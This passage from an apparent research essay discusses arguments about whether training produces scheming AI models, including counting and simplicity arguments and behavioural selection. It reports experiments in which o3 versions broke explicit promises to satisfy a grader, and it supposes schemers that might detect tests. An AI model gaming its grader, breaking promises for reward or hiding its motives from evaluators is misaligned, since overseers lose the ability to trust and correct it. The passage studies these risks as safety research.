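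Several people who replied to the essay counted programs or weight settings instead of functions. Suppose every program has 100,000 bits. If a rule takes k bits to specify, the other 100,000 − k bits are free, so 2^(100,000 − k) programs follow that rule. A table of the 992 training answers takes about 14,200 bits. If addition takes 1,000 bits, programs that add outnumber programs that use the table by about 2^13,200 to one, whatever the table programs do with other sums. This count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. One participant argued that it still favours unintended goals, because specifying only "the goal is" and leaving the next bits free takes fewer bits than specifying "the goal is helpfulness", and random bits will almost never spell "helpfulness".

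This answers the objection about overfitting, but it also turns the counting argument into a simplicity argument, because the rules with the most programs are now those that take the fewest bits to specify. The number of bits depends on the language. In the code based on use, programs with the goal of helpfulness would outnumber those with the goal of money by 512 to one. If we count weight settings instead, the network takes the place of the language, but we still need a distribution over weights and some way to tell which settings produce schemers.

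Another participant pointed out that a few levels with a randomly placed coin were enough to make CoinRun agents seek it, although countless strange goals also fitted those levels. The reply was that CoinRun agents cannot scheme. An agent that doesn't understand its training does well only if its goal fits the training levels, whereas a schemer can do well with almost any goal. So success with simple agents is weak evidence about models that do understand their training.

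Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate place for its goal. Training a whole network for its task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts, so they expect networks to learn patterns of behaviour that people then describe as goals. If they are right, the counts of goals and the estimates of pointer length lose much of their meaning. A forecaster would still have to predict how the model will behave when it has a chance to gain power.

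Belrose and Pope object to the simplicity argument for scheming on the grounds that networks favour functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. But smoothness is itself a measure of simplicity. A reader of Hubinger's 2019 post *Inductive biases stick around* noted that smoothness and description length can disagree, since a tall square wave has a short description but is not smooth. A schemer could likewise have a short description and behave abruptly, and the two measures would then support opposite forecasts. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting the arguments for scheming doesn't justify so low a figure, and they argue only briefly that training disfavours scheming.

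### Motives that training rewards

Forecasters can also ask which motives earn the most reward, as Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris did in their 2025 behavioural selection model. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Jan Betley, 2026) quotes their definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI that influences its actions. For example, one pattern might make a robot grab any trash it sees. A pattern's influence is the degree to which the AI would have acted differently without it, and selection can increase or decrease that influence.

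Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 coding tasks, the automatic tests accept only a cheat that the developers don't want. A model that does what the developers want passes 980 tasks, while a model whose goal is reward passes all 1,000, as does a schemer that needs a high score to stay in place. This comparison doesn't depend on the choice of language or coordinate system, because the scores depend only on behaviour.

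In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models come to follow the grader, the automatic process that scores their outputs. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

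| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to the grader's perceived preferences. In 14 evaluations of coding style, such as the use of double quotation marks, later versions also favoured the grader's preferences more on average, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between tests. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, a version trained to cheat for reward shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

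These measurements compare what two copies of a model do, so they don't require a measure of simplicity. But they can't identify schemers, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to strengthen reward-seeking, because following the grader scores well in many environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, reward-seeking that starts out less likely can still dominate after training if variety increases enough.

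As a crude model, suppose a strategy's final influence is its starting probability multiplied by the number of episodes in which it can earn reward, and 10,000 episodes are split evenly among the environments. Each environment has its own trick, which earns reward only there and has a starting probability of 1%. Reward-seeking starts at 0.01% but works everywhere. With 10 environments, each trick gets 1% of 1,000, or 10, and reward-seeking gets 0.01% of 10,000, or 1. With 1,000 environments, each trick gets only 0.1, while reward-seeking still gets 1. Reward-seeking overtakes each trick once there are more than 100 environments, and halving its starting probability doubles that threshold.

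The starting probabilities matter most when training rarely rewards the better strategy. In the experiments of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a familiar key usually worked, but a model sometimes had to switch to something else. Reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy. But when switching was rarely needed, training strengthened the existing preference and did worse than no training. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates a related effect, in which "rich-get-richer" dynamics make the outcome depend on the starting model.

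Choosing these starting probabilities can reintroduce a coding assumption. For reward-seeking, researchers can partly avoid this by sampling a model's reasoning before reinforcement learning and counting how often the reasoning refers to the grader, although beliefs about the grader can affect a model's actions without appearing in its written reasoning. If a forecaster instead sets the probability to 2^−K, an error of 50 bits in K changes the number of environments needed in the crude calculation by a factor of about 10^15.

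The hypothesis about variety also depends on what counts as one strategy. Any collection of local tricks can share a name, just as "woin" covers the coin in some levels and the wall in others. Variety favours a strategy only if rewarding it in one environment strengthens it in others, and whether that happens depends on how the network represents the strategy. Researchers can test this, however they name the strategies, by training a model in one environment and checking whether its behaviour changes in others.

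Motives that earn equal reward don't necessarily grow at the same rate, either. In the two-goal learner, the coin and the edge were equally good guides in training, but the coin's effective weight grew faster because its input had a larger scale. The selection account is therefore more reliable for predicting that a flawed grader will work against the intended motive than for choosing between motives that earn the same reward.

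A schemer and a model that wants reward for its own sake can get the same reward in training, so selecting for reward can't distinguish them. Predicting which will emerge requires a further claim about the starting model or about simplicity, and a claim based on pointer length again depends on the choice of code. An experiment might distinguish them after training. As Højmark and colleagues note, a model that pleases graders only as a means to an end has no reason to continue once the graders can no longer affect what it cares about. Researchers could try to convince a model that this has happened and see whether its behaviour changes, though a capable schemer might suspect a test.
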